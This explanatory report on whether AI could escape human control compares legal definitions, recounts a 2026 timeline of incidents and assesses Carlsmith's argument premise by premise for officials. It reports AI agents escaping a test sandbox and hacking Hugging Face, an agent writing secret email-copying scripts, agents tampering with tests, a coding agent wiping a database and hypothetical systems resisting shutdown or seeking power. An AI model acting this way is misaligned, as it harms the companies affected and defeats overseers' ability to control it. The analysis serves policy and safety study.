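# Whether advanced AI could take control from humanity, and who is competent to judge it

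## The question and why regulators now face it

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In its most severe form, AI takeover, AI systems rather than people would determine humanity's future. Some AI researchers think this could happen within a decade. Others think it is implausible or regard any estimate of its probability as guesswork. Governments still have to decide how to respond, since doing nothing is also a decision, but very few of the officials who advise them could settle the question from their own knowledge.

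### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, the model behind a chatbot can draft letters, write computer code and answer chemistry questions. Engineers train the model on very large amounts of text and adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. Because they do not program each ability separately, they then test the model to find out what it can do.

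An AI agent is a general-purpose model that developers have given tools and a task. It can run programs, search the web and send messages, and it takes many steps without a person approving each one. Developers sometimes run hundreds of agents together, in what the press calls a swarm.

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. One cause, described in a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, is a badly specified goal, which leads the system to pursue something its developers did not intend. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests may tamper with the tests. Misalignment does not imply malice. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2025 that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

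Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. Many who expect it think it will arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Developers already rely heavily on their models to write code and run experiments, but fully autonomous self-improvement had not happened by November 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

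Loss of control is easy to confuse with misuse and ordinary malfunction. In misuse, a person intends the harm, such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and police work or limits on access can address it. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends the harm. For example, a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer relies on it, and the operator corrects or withdraws the product. Loss of control can involve a system that works extremely well towards an end that nobody responsible for it wants, after people have lost the ability to stop it without unacceptable harm. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. This is defensible because in both cases the system departs from what its makers intended, but it can mislead regulators because, once control is lost, they may no longer be able to have the product recalled.

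The boundaries between these risks are not sharp. The House of Lords Library points out that someone might deliberately build a system to be hard to control. That would be both misuse and loss of control. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* cites an example from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, in which armed forces rely on a subtly misaligned system for decisions about nuclear weapons while people remain formally in charge. The distinction still affects priorities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI safety, told the news agency AFP, in an article that The Standard carried, that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two.

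### From Turing to the autumn of 2026

The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* recounts that Alan Turing, the British mathematician, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and that less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the mechanism that now dominates the discussion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". None of the three men had such a system to examine, so they reasoned from what a very capable, goal-pursuing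 machine would be like.

In 2023 the question became political. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months, but they continued. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, as it should with nuclear war and pandemics. According to The Korea Times, more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a signature tells officials little more than that the signatory took the risk seriously. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England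 signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control" among the substantial risks of advanced AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta later found breaches of their own. The public alarm came in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that some people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that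 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. This was the most quoted number in the debate, but within a week The Korea Times had misattributed it to Coxon, while The Standard and The Straits Times credited it to Hubinger.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, AI had begun to speed up AI development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei granted that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm that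 was equally misaligned could do catastrophic harm. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

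Sceptics objected for different reasons. Many suspected marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and a technology that might end the world sounds powerful. That suspicion is a fair reason to discount a chief executive's rhetoric, but it explains a resignation less well and does not settle whether the claim is true. Others said that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses, discrimination and misinformation. This objection is about priorities and could be right even if the risk is real. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, criticised the estimates themselves. He told AFP that the percentages were "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation was still controllable, though he too wanted governments to regulate.

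Abbass has a point about the percentages that believers should concede. People in the industry call a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). The Straits Times quotes Musk at up to 20 per cent for the destruction of humanity and Amodei at 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly". Those are different events, so the two numbers cannot confirm or contradict each other.

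On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them. At the end of the month the directors of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

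Burnham read the directors' conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to let the US government temporarily halt dangerous development. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

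By then, the companies' own reasoning implied that governments would have to address the question. Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would overtake it. A company that believes this will not stop alone, and Amodei notes that some forms of joint restraint are legally difficult without government support. President Trump rejected new guardrails on 14 September, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety limits. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wrote to ask ministers whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack.

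### Why the question is hard for a regulator

An aviation authority can count crashes per million flights, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers, and a takeover might leave no authority to record it. Whether milder cases exist depends on the definition of loss of control. Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, with the Hugging Face attack in mind. Under the strict definition, control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain, so an episode with minimal damage does not qualify. Risk can sometimes be estimated without a track record. Nuclear engineers use the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. For AI takeover, there is no agreed list of the parts that could fail or how often they would.

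The claim also concerns systems that do not yet exist. Russell stressed in September that fears of extinction do not apply to current AI. The Korea Times summarises the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that today's systems show early signs of some relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control, and that the likelihood and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". All evidence therefore has to be extrapolated to future systems, whether a believer is citing an escaped agent or a sceptic is citing a chatbot's blunders.

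Regulators also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. The AI Security Institute's directors warn in a letter, summarised by Inc. Russia, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The directors admit that many of their own statistics come from developers' internal assessments. Even a well-equipped public body needs a developer's permission to examine its models. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The best-informed witnesses therefore often work, or used to work, for the companies under scrutiny. These witnesses have mixed interests, since a developer may gain by making its product sound formidable and also by making it sound safe.

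Finally, a mistake in either direction could do great harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people would die because of a needless delay, and American officials fear that it would also give China the lead. Dismissing a real risk could do far more harm, because people might never regain control once they lost it. A legislature can at least repeal an unnecessary rule, even though it cannot recover the lost years. This difference is a reason for care, but officials cannot infer from it how likely the danger is or whether a given rule would reduce it.

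### The official's task

An official who has to advise on the risk can take the work in this order:

1. Fix the question: which outcome, by what date, and how severe.
2. Break the argument for the risk into separate claims. A person can accept that agents disobey instructions and still doubt that they could overpower a state.
3. Decide who is competent to judge each claim. An engineer who knows how training shapes a model may know little about how governments and power grids withstand attack.
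4. Read surveys of researchers and the probabilities of forecasters for what they measure, with attention to who answered and what event the question described.
5. Weigh tests and incidents by what they reveal about a system's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its opportunity (what its surroundings let it do).
6. Separate what the office's own staff can check from what they must borrow, and obtain the missing expertise from people whose interests are known.
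7. Decide while the experts still disagree, and record what evidence would change the decision.

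## What counts as loss of control

Two engineers who agree on all the facts may give an official opposite answers about whether people could lose control of AI, because they define loss of control differently. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and its developer stops it two days later. One engineer counts any serious disobedience as loss of control, so she says the risk exists because the event has already happened. The other counts only events that people cannot easily undo, so he says nothing of the kind has ever occurred. More evidence about the agent would not settle their disagreement, and the question can't be answered until the official says which kind of event it is about.

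Other industries offer little help in defining loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, looked at how safety engineers use the phrase. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. The researchers found no agreed meaning in the literature on AI either. They worry that officials will therefore raise false alarms over minor events and miss early warnings of major ones.

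### Four official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* has the strictest official definition. In the 2025 edition, a loss counted only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a loss would count if recovery was possible but extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues included such cases in the 2026 edition.

The European Union uses a much wider definition in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI). The chairs who led its drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a binding law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The legislature mentioned loss of control in the law but did not include it among the defined terms, according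 to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The widest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that Congress had not enacted by February 2026, the date of AGORA's copy.

| Text | What counts | Harm required | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Systems operate "outside of anyone's control" | None in the definition, though the discussion concerns severe scenarios | Yes: "either extremely costly or impossible" |
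| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | None in the definition | No |
| SB 53, in the AGORA copy | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; separately, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk | One death or injury for a reportable loss of control; for catastrophic risk, death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
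| U.S. Senate bill | Any of seven behaviours, such as a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" | None for six of the seven; the last must be "harmful to humanity" | No |

The EU definition depends heavily on the word "reliably". A user whose AI cheats on a task cannot reliably direct it, so Stix and colleagues think one can argue that loss of control in this sense already happens. They also mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Regaining control was simple, so even a generous reading of the *International AI Safety Report* definition excludes the episode. The Code mentions lasting damage only as one of six characteristics that help a company recognise a systemic risk, broadly one that could significantly affect the EU market or society as a whole. An incident could therefore count as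 loss of control under the EU definition even if people reversed it within hours.

Under SB 53, the outcome matters more. A developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The thresholds for catastrophic risk apply to a single incident, and a fall in share value does not count as property damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Some events without casualties are also reportable. For example, a developer must report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. But if a model openly ignored its developer for a year and hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it.

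The Senate bill has the opposite problem, because its definition is too broad. It applies to any AI system, so a spam filter that deletes a wanted email would literally qualify, because it "behaves contrary to its instruction". A broad definition suits the senators' purpose, which is to have the Department of Energy test advanced models and collect data on how likely various incidents are. However, an official could learn almost nothing about the chance of an AI takeover from a count of all such incidents.

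### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues suggest that officials should think in degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could reasonably fall under at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They order events by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees:

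- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in damage, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and floods, so another analyst could defend a much lower line. All 12 scenarios are above either line, since the least damaging would cost about $30 billion. When researchers describe a loss of control in enough detail to estimate its cost,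 they seem to mean something far worse than a disobedient agent.

Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for it as for severity. An event that lasts for decades but costs little therefore has no proper place on their graph, a weakness that matters for policy. They acknowledge that economic impact is an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are inexact.

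Even at their highest degree, where people lose control permanently, humanity could survive. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that the result might be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity. He thinks governments should prepare differently depending on whether recovery would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If recovery is possible, they can plan an emergency response, such as shutting down networks or data centres. Otherwise, they have to make infrastructure harder to seize beforehand.

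### Control as setting and achieving goals

None of these definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be met anyway don't count, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise.

On one view, a person or group needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The goals of its parts must also be compatible with its overall goals. AI could undermine any of these. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may lose the capacity to decide cases properly. The courts would then have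 lost some control without any AI gaining it.

On this account, the question is always who is in control and at what level. A company may lose control of one software agent but keep control of its business. A government may keep control of its ministries while some of its citizens lose control of their own affairs.

Chin and colleagues' definition is useful for finding weaknesses, but it would make a poor threshold for regulation. They leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, and they accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. By this definition, AI could clearly cause loss of control, but knowing that would not tell an official how bad the loss might be. The definition does cover a case that the legal texts mostly omit, in which control is lost even though every machine follows its instructions.

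### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when AI systems undermine oversight, for example by disabling the software that monitors them, and passive when people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to the active kind and discuss over-reliance on AI under risks to human autonomy. An official who reads only the section on loss of control could easily conclude that passive loss is not a concern.

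Passive loss is usually slow, but active loss can be slow too, for example if an AI undermined oversight a little at a time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish decisive loss, an open and quick takeover, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss of control.

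The best-known account of passive loss is Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 work on "gradual disempowerment". As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives within the economy, culture and states could cause each to drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI rebelling. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken, and workers could no longer put pressure on the government by going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's influence.

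Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an "accidental" loss of control, together with failures in which many AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These make sense for fast failures but seem much less useful against gradual disempowerment, since switching off an AI that everyone depends on could cause the damage that the government wants to avoid.

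### Three invented cases

The definitions are easier to compare when one applies them to the same events:

- The escaped agent: an agent leaves its test environment against instructions and enters another company's server. Staff stop it after two days. It hurts nobody, and the clean-up is cheap.
- The hidden copies: a model copies itself, against its developer's rules, to servers that nobody can identify. The copies run for years but do little except use some computing power.
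- The payment system: over 15 years, a state hands its payments to AI, which does what its operators ask. The staff who knew the old procedures have retired. Without the AI, the state could not pay wages or pensions for months.

| Definition | Escaped agent | Hidden copies | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No, because staff regain control cheaply | Yes, if finding the copies is extremely costly or impossible | Not in their section, which excludes passive loss |
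| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Arguably yes, because staff could not reliably direct it | Yes, because nobody can shut the copies down | Unclear: operators can shut it down, but at a terrible price |
| SB 53, in the AGORA copy | Not reportable, unless the deception rule applies | Not reportable without injury, unless the deception rule applies | No, because the AI evades nobody |
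| U.S. Senate bill | Yes | Yes | No, because the AI follows instructions |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation by cost, but too persistent to fit the description | Outside their scope, as a form of disempowerment |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the developer, briefly | Yes for the developer, but not for most other people | Depends on whether the state can still change its goals and achieve them |
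| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Possibly, as part of a wider pattern |

The Senate bill's definition gives the most awkward results. It covers the escaped agent, which did almost no harm, and leaves out the payment system, whose failure could hurt millions of people. That is a serious drawback for an official who wants to use it to set priorities.

The hidden copies show why damage alone is not a sufficient test. Barrett and colleagues describe two views of such cases. One is that losing control of an AI is itself a harm. The more common view is that it is a hazard, a state of affairs that can lead to harm. An official who takes the second view can still care about the copies, because they might later do something worse and nobody would be able to stop them. But an official who counts only harm that has already occurred would overlook the copies until it was too late to prevent any.

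The payment system is the hardest case. Electricity is a good counterexample to treating all dependence as loss of control, since the state cannot run its payments without it either, and nobody thinks that electricity has taken control. An AI differs from electricity because it may make decisions, such as whose payment to block. If officials can still understand and change those decisions, the state depends on the AI but is in control. If they can neither change the decisions nor do without the AI, the state has lost control of its payments in a sense that matters.

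People who share a definition of loss of control can still disagree about what it covers. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues verbatim, yet he includes overdependence on AI when people lose control over infrastructure or cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. An official who copies an official definition therefore still has to say how it applies to passive loss of control.

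### What to write down before consulting anyone

An official should make four choices before asking experts for their views:

1. Severity: what is the least harmful event that counts? It could be one injury, 50 deaths, $1.4 billion in damage or human extinction. The official should also say whether a loss of control counts if it has not yet harmed anyone.
2. Reversibility: must it be impossible to regain control, or is it enough that doing so would be extremely costly? "Extremely costly" needs a figure, such as a sum of money or a number of months without essential services.
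3. Time span: by what date must the event happen, how long must it last, and how slowly may it develop? A question about sudden events will exclude gradual disempowerment.
4. Human intent: does the event count if someone releases the system on purpose? Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since a person might direct an AI to undermine control out of malice or because they believe it should be free. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the answer is less clear, because much of the definition depends on what the system's designers or operators intended.

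For active loss, the official might ask, "Before the end of 2035, will AI systems operate for at least six months without any company or government being able to stop them, and cause more than 50 deaths or $1.4 billion in damage, whether or not a person released them deliberately?" Passive loss needs a separate question, such as whether a state will be unable to change how its AI makes decisions and unable to restore its payments within a month of switching that AI off.

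## The argument for the risk, claim by claim

People who reject the argument that AI could escape control often reject different parts of it. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs, doubts that current methods will produce machines clever enough to escape control, while the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that clever machines would seek power over humanity. Either could be right while the other is wrong, so an official has to separate the argument into its claims before asking anyone to judge it.

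Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one of the most careful versions. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, and argued in six steps that AI might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His last step is that this would be a catastrophe. An official can leave that step out, because people could lose control whether or not a future run by machines turned out well. The argument for active loss of control then has five premises:

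1. AI systems will gain the capabilities they need to defeat human countermeasures. (Forecast)
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with human intentions. (Empirical now for small conflicts, a forecast for grave ones)
3. They will act on those goals by seeking power or resisting control. (Mainly conceptual)
4. People will deploy them where they have the opportunity to succeed. (Largely empirical now)
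5. People will not detect and correct the problem in time. (Forecast)

An official can check an empirical premise against existing systems and companies. A forecast is about systems that do not exist yet or events that have not happened. A conceptual premise depends on reasoning, here about what an agent with a given goal would have grounds to do.

Bengio and colleagues sort the same material into three requirements for loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. A locksmith is able to break into a house, but he will do it only if he is inclined to and finds the house unguarded. Premise 1 is about capability, premises 2 and 3 are about propensity, and premise 4 is about opportunity. Premise 5 is about the people who are supposed to intervene. In this argument, a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and changes its plan when something gets in the way, whether or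 not it is conscious.

### Premise 1: AI will become capable enough

Humans transformed the planet because they can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that the human brain is the limit of these abilities, since it has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its software is easy to copy. When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, he stressed that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people cannot do.

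In Carlsmith's argument, the system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion, but it need not be better at everything. It must also be able to make plans and understand what it would gain from power. Such a system might steal or earn money, rent computers, pay people to work for it and hide behind a shell company. Bengio and colleagues add the ability to evade oversight, for example by recognising when it is being tested. They think that a system would need to combine several of these abilities over long periods, which was beyond the systems of early 2026.

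Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports a September talk in Paris in which LeCun said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not lead to human-like intelligence. They mostly learn to predict the next word, whereas he thinks a machine needs an internal model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2018 that the underlying method works poorly in situations unlike its training data. Marcus still signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so a person can doubt the technology's capability and still be concerned about the risk.

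Even if LeCun's objection is correct, premise 1 could still come true later. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build machines that understand the physical world, and if it succeeded, the premise would become more likely. The company also gives him a commercial interest in the view that his rivals' approach is a dead end.

A system may not need human-like intelligence either, since it might be a formidable hacker even if it could not load a dishwasher. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who are among the best-known sceptics of AI takeover, call this "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to excel at some hard tasks while it fails at easier ones. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they made too little of it and say this mistake led them to underestimate how fast AI could improve in cybersecurity.

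I think the better objection is that intelligence does not guarantee power.

Carlsmith himself raises the objection that greater intelligence may not be enough to take control. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A skilled hacker fails against better defences, and the defenders will have AI too. A machine that outdid every individual scientist could still lose to a state with thousands of scientists and obedient AI systems of its own. Carlsmith answers that people would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable systems were misaligned and also drove most scientific and economic growth. That is plausible, but it describes a world very different from today's, and tests on current models cannot show whether or when that world will arrive.

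### Premise 2: some systems will have conflicting goals

Developers cannot write down everything that people value, so they reward a model for a stand-in. Goal misspecification occurs when the stand-in is wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent whose trainers rewarded it for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In Stuart Russell's 2019 example, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

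Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The trainers could have fixed the tomato problem by measuring the soil instead of the view, but the coin problem is harder to notice beforehand because the agent behaves correctly until the coin moves.

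Sceptics accept that such failures happen but doubt they will become grave enough to cause a takeover. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not something to fear. A takeover requires a system that places little value on humanity keeping power, or that values another goal enough to accept the loss. Thorstad says no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and many involve very simple systems. He put Russell's example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to infect anyone because its aim would be to save lives and avoid needless harm. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar objection to Russell in a 2019 essay. She found it implausible that a machine could surpass human intelligence and still lack the common sense to understand what people meant.

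Believers reply that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. A more intelligent version would be better at losing, but even if it learned what people mean by "good", it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

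GPT-4o's refusal is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable agent would behave on a long task. Thorstad also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as developers train systems in more varied situations. This may be true, but Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their rewards. In one experiment, training with human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

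Premise 2 is therefore secure if it means only that some systems will pursue things nobody intended. The stronger claim, that the conflict will be deep enough to lead a system to disempower people, is a forecast, and Thorstad is right that small failures do not establish it.

### Premise 3: they will seek power

The next claim is that a system with an odd goal would have a reason to resist people. Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. He called this instrumental convergence. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would also help with almost any goal.

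Believers in the risk think AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a capable power-seeking agent would try to stop people from containing it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the effort.

LeCun objects that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, according to the French news report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He argues that machines should not have this drive because they did not evolve. But Bostrom's argument does not require it. The coffee robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from doing its job.

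Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to blur:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power.
- They are likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

The argument for AI takeover needs the last claim, but the first does not imply it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the matter mathematically. They defined power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aimed to show that most goals, in a defined sense, favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish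 the last claim either.

The bank example works because Thorstad's other values hold him back. Believers fear that an AI would lack such values or hold them too weakly, so their reply depends on the strong form of premise 2. If they cannot defend that form, instrumental convergence is not enough to support their reply.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two. It argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but often predicts little about what an agent will do, and that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If this is correct, officials should take little comfort from a weak system that shows no sign of seeking power, because the tendency may only matter once a system has a realistic chance of gaining it.

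### Premise 4: people will give them the opportunity

A system that could escape control and would tend to do so still needs a way to act. Bengio and colleagues consider how critical its deployment setting is, what it can access and what its operators permit it to do. An agent with access to a cloud computing account might be able to rent a server and copy itself onto it, but a chatbot that answers customers' questions cannot.

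The case for this premise is mainly commercial. An assistant that asks for approval at every step saves less time than one that does the work without asking. A company that restricts its agents may also lose customers to a rival that does not. Carlsmith estimated an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build planning, strategically aware systems, assuming they become feasible.

Narayanan and Kapoor took a more optimistic view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

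LeCun blames the summer's incidents on bad engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the OpenAI agents did what people had asked, but that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable".

Even if he is right about the cause, premise 4 still stands, because it concerns what companies will do, not what they could do. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before the public has access to a model. These concessions are significant because an AI company that neglects known precautions undermines the case for expecting people to stay in control without major changes.

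Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to cause a catastrophe. They argue that it would have to do harm by some particular means, such as a cyberattack or a pathogen, and that governments can strengthen the defences against each. Carlsmith would agree that defences matter, but he warns that a real takeover attempt would probably involve methods that people are poorly placed to anticipate. Defending against known methods lowers the risk, but an agent might still find others.

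An official can investigate this premise today by asking companies what their agents can access, which actions the agents can take without approval, and who can revoke that permission.

### Premise 5: people will not correct the problem in time

The reassuring view is that AI, like most dangerous technologies, will give some warning, and that people will respond. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that AI develops gradually in several fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He thinks that, with proper standards, AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

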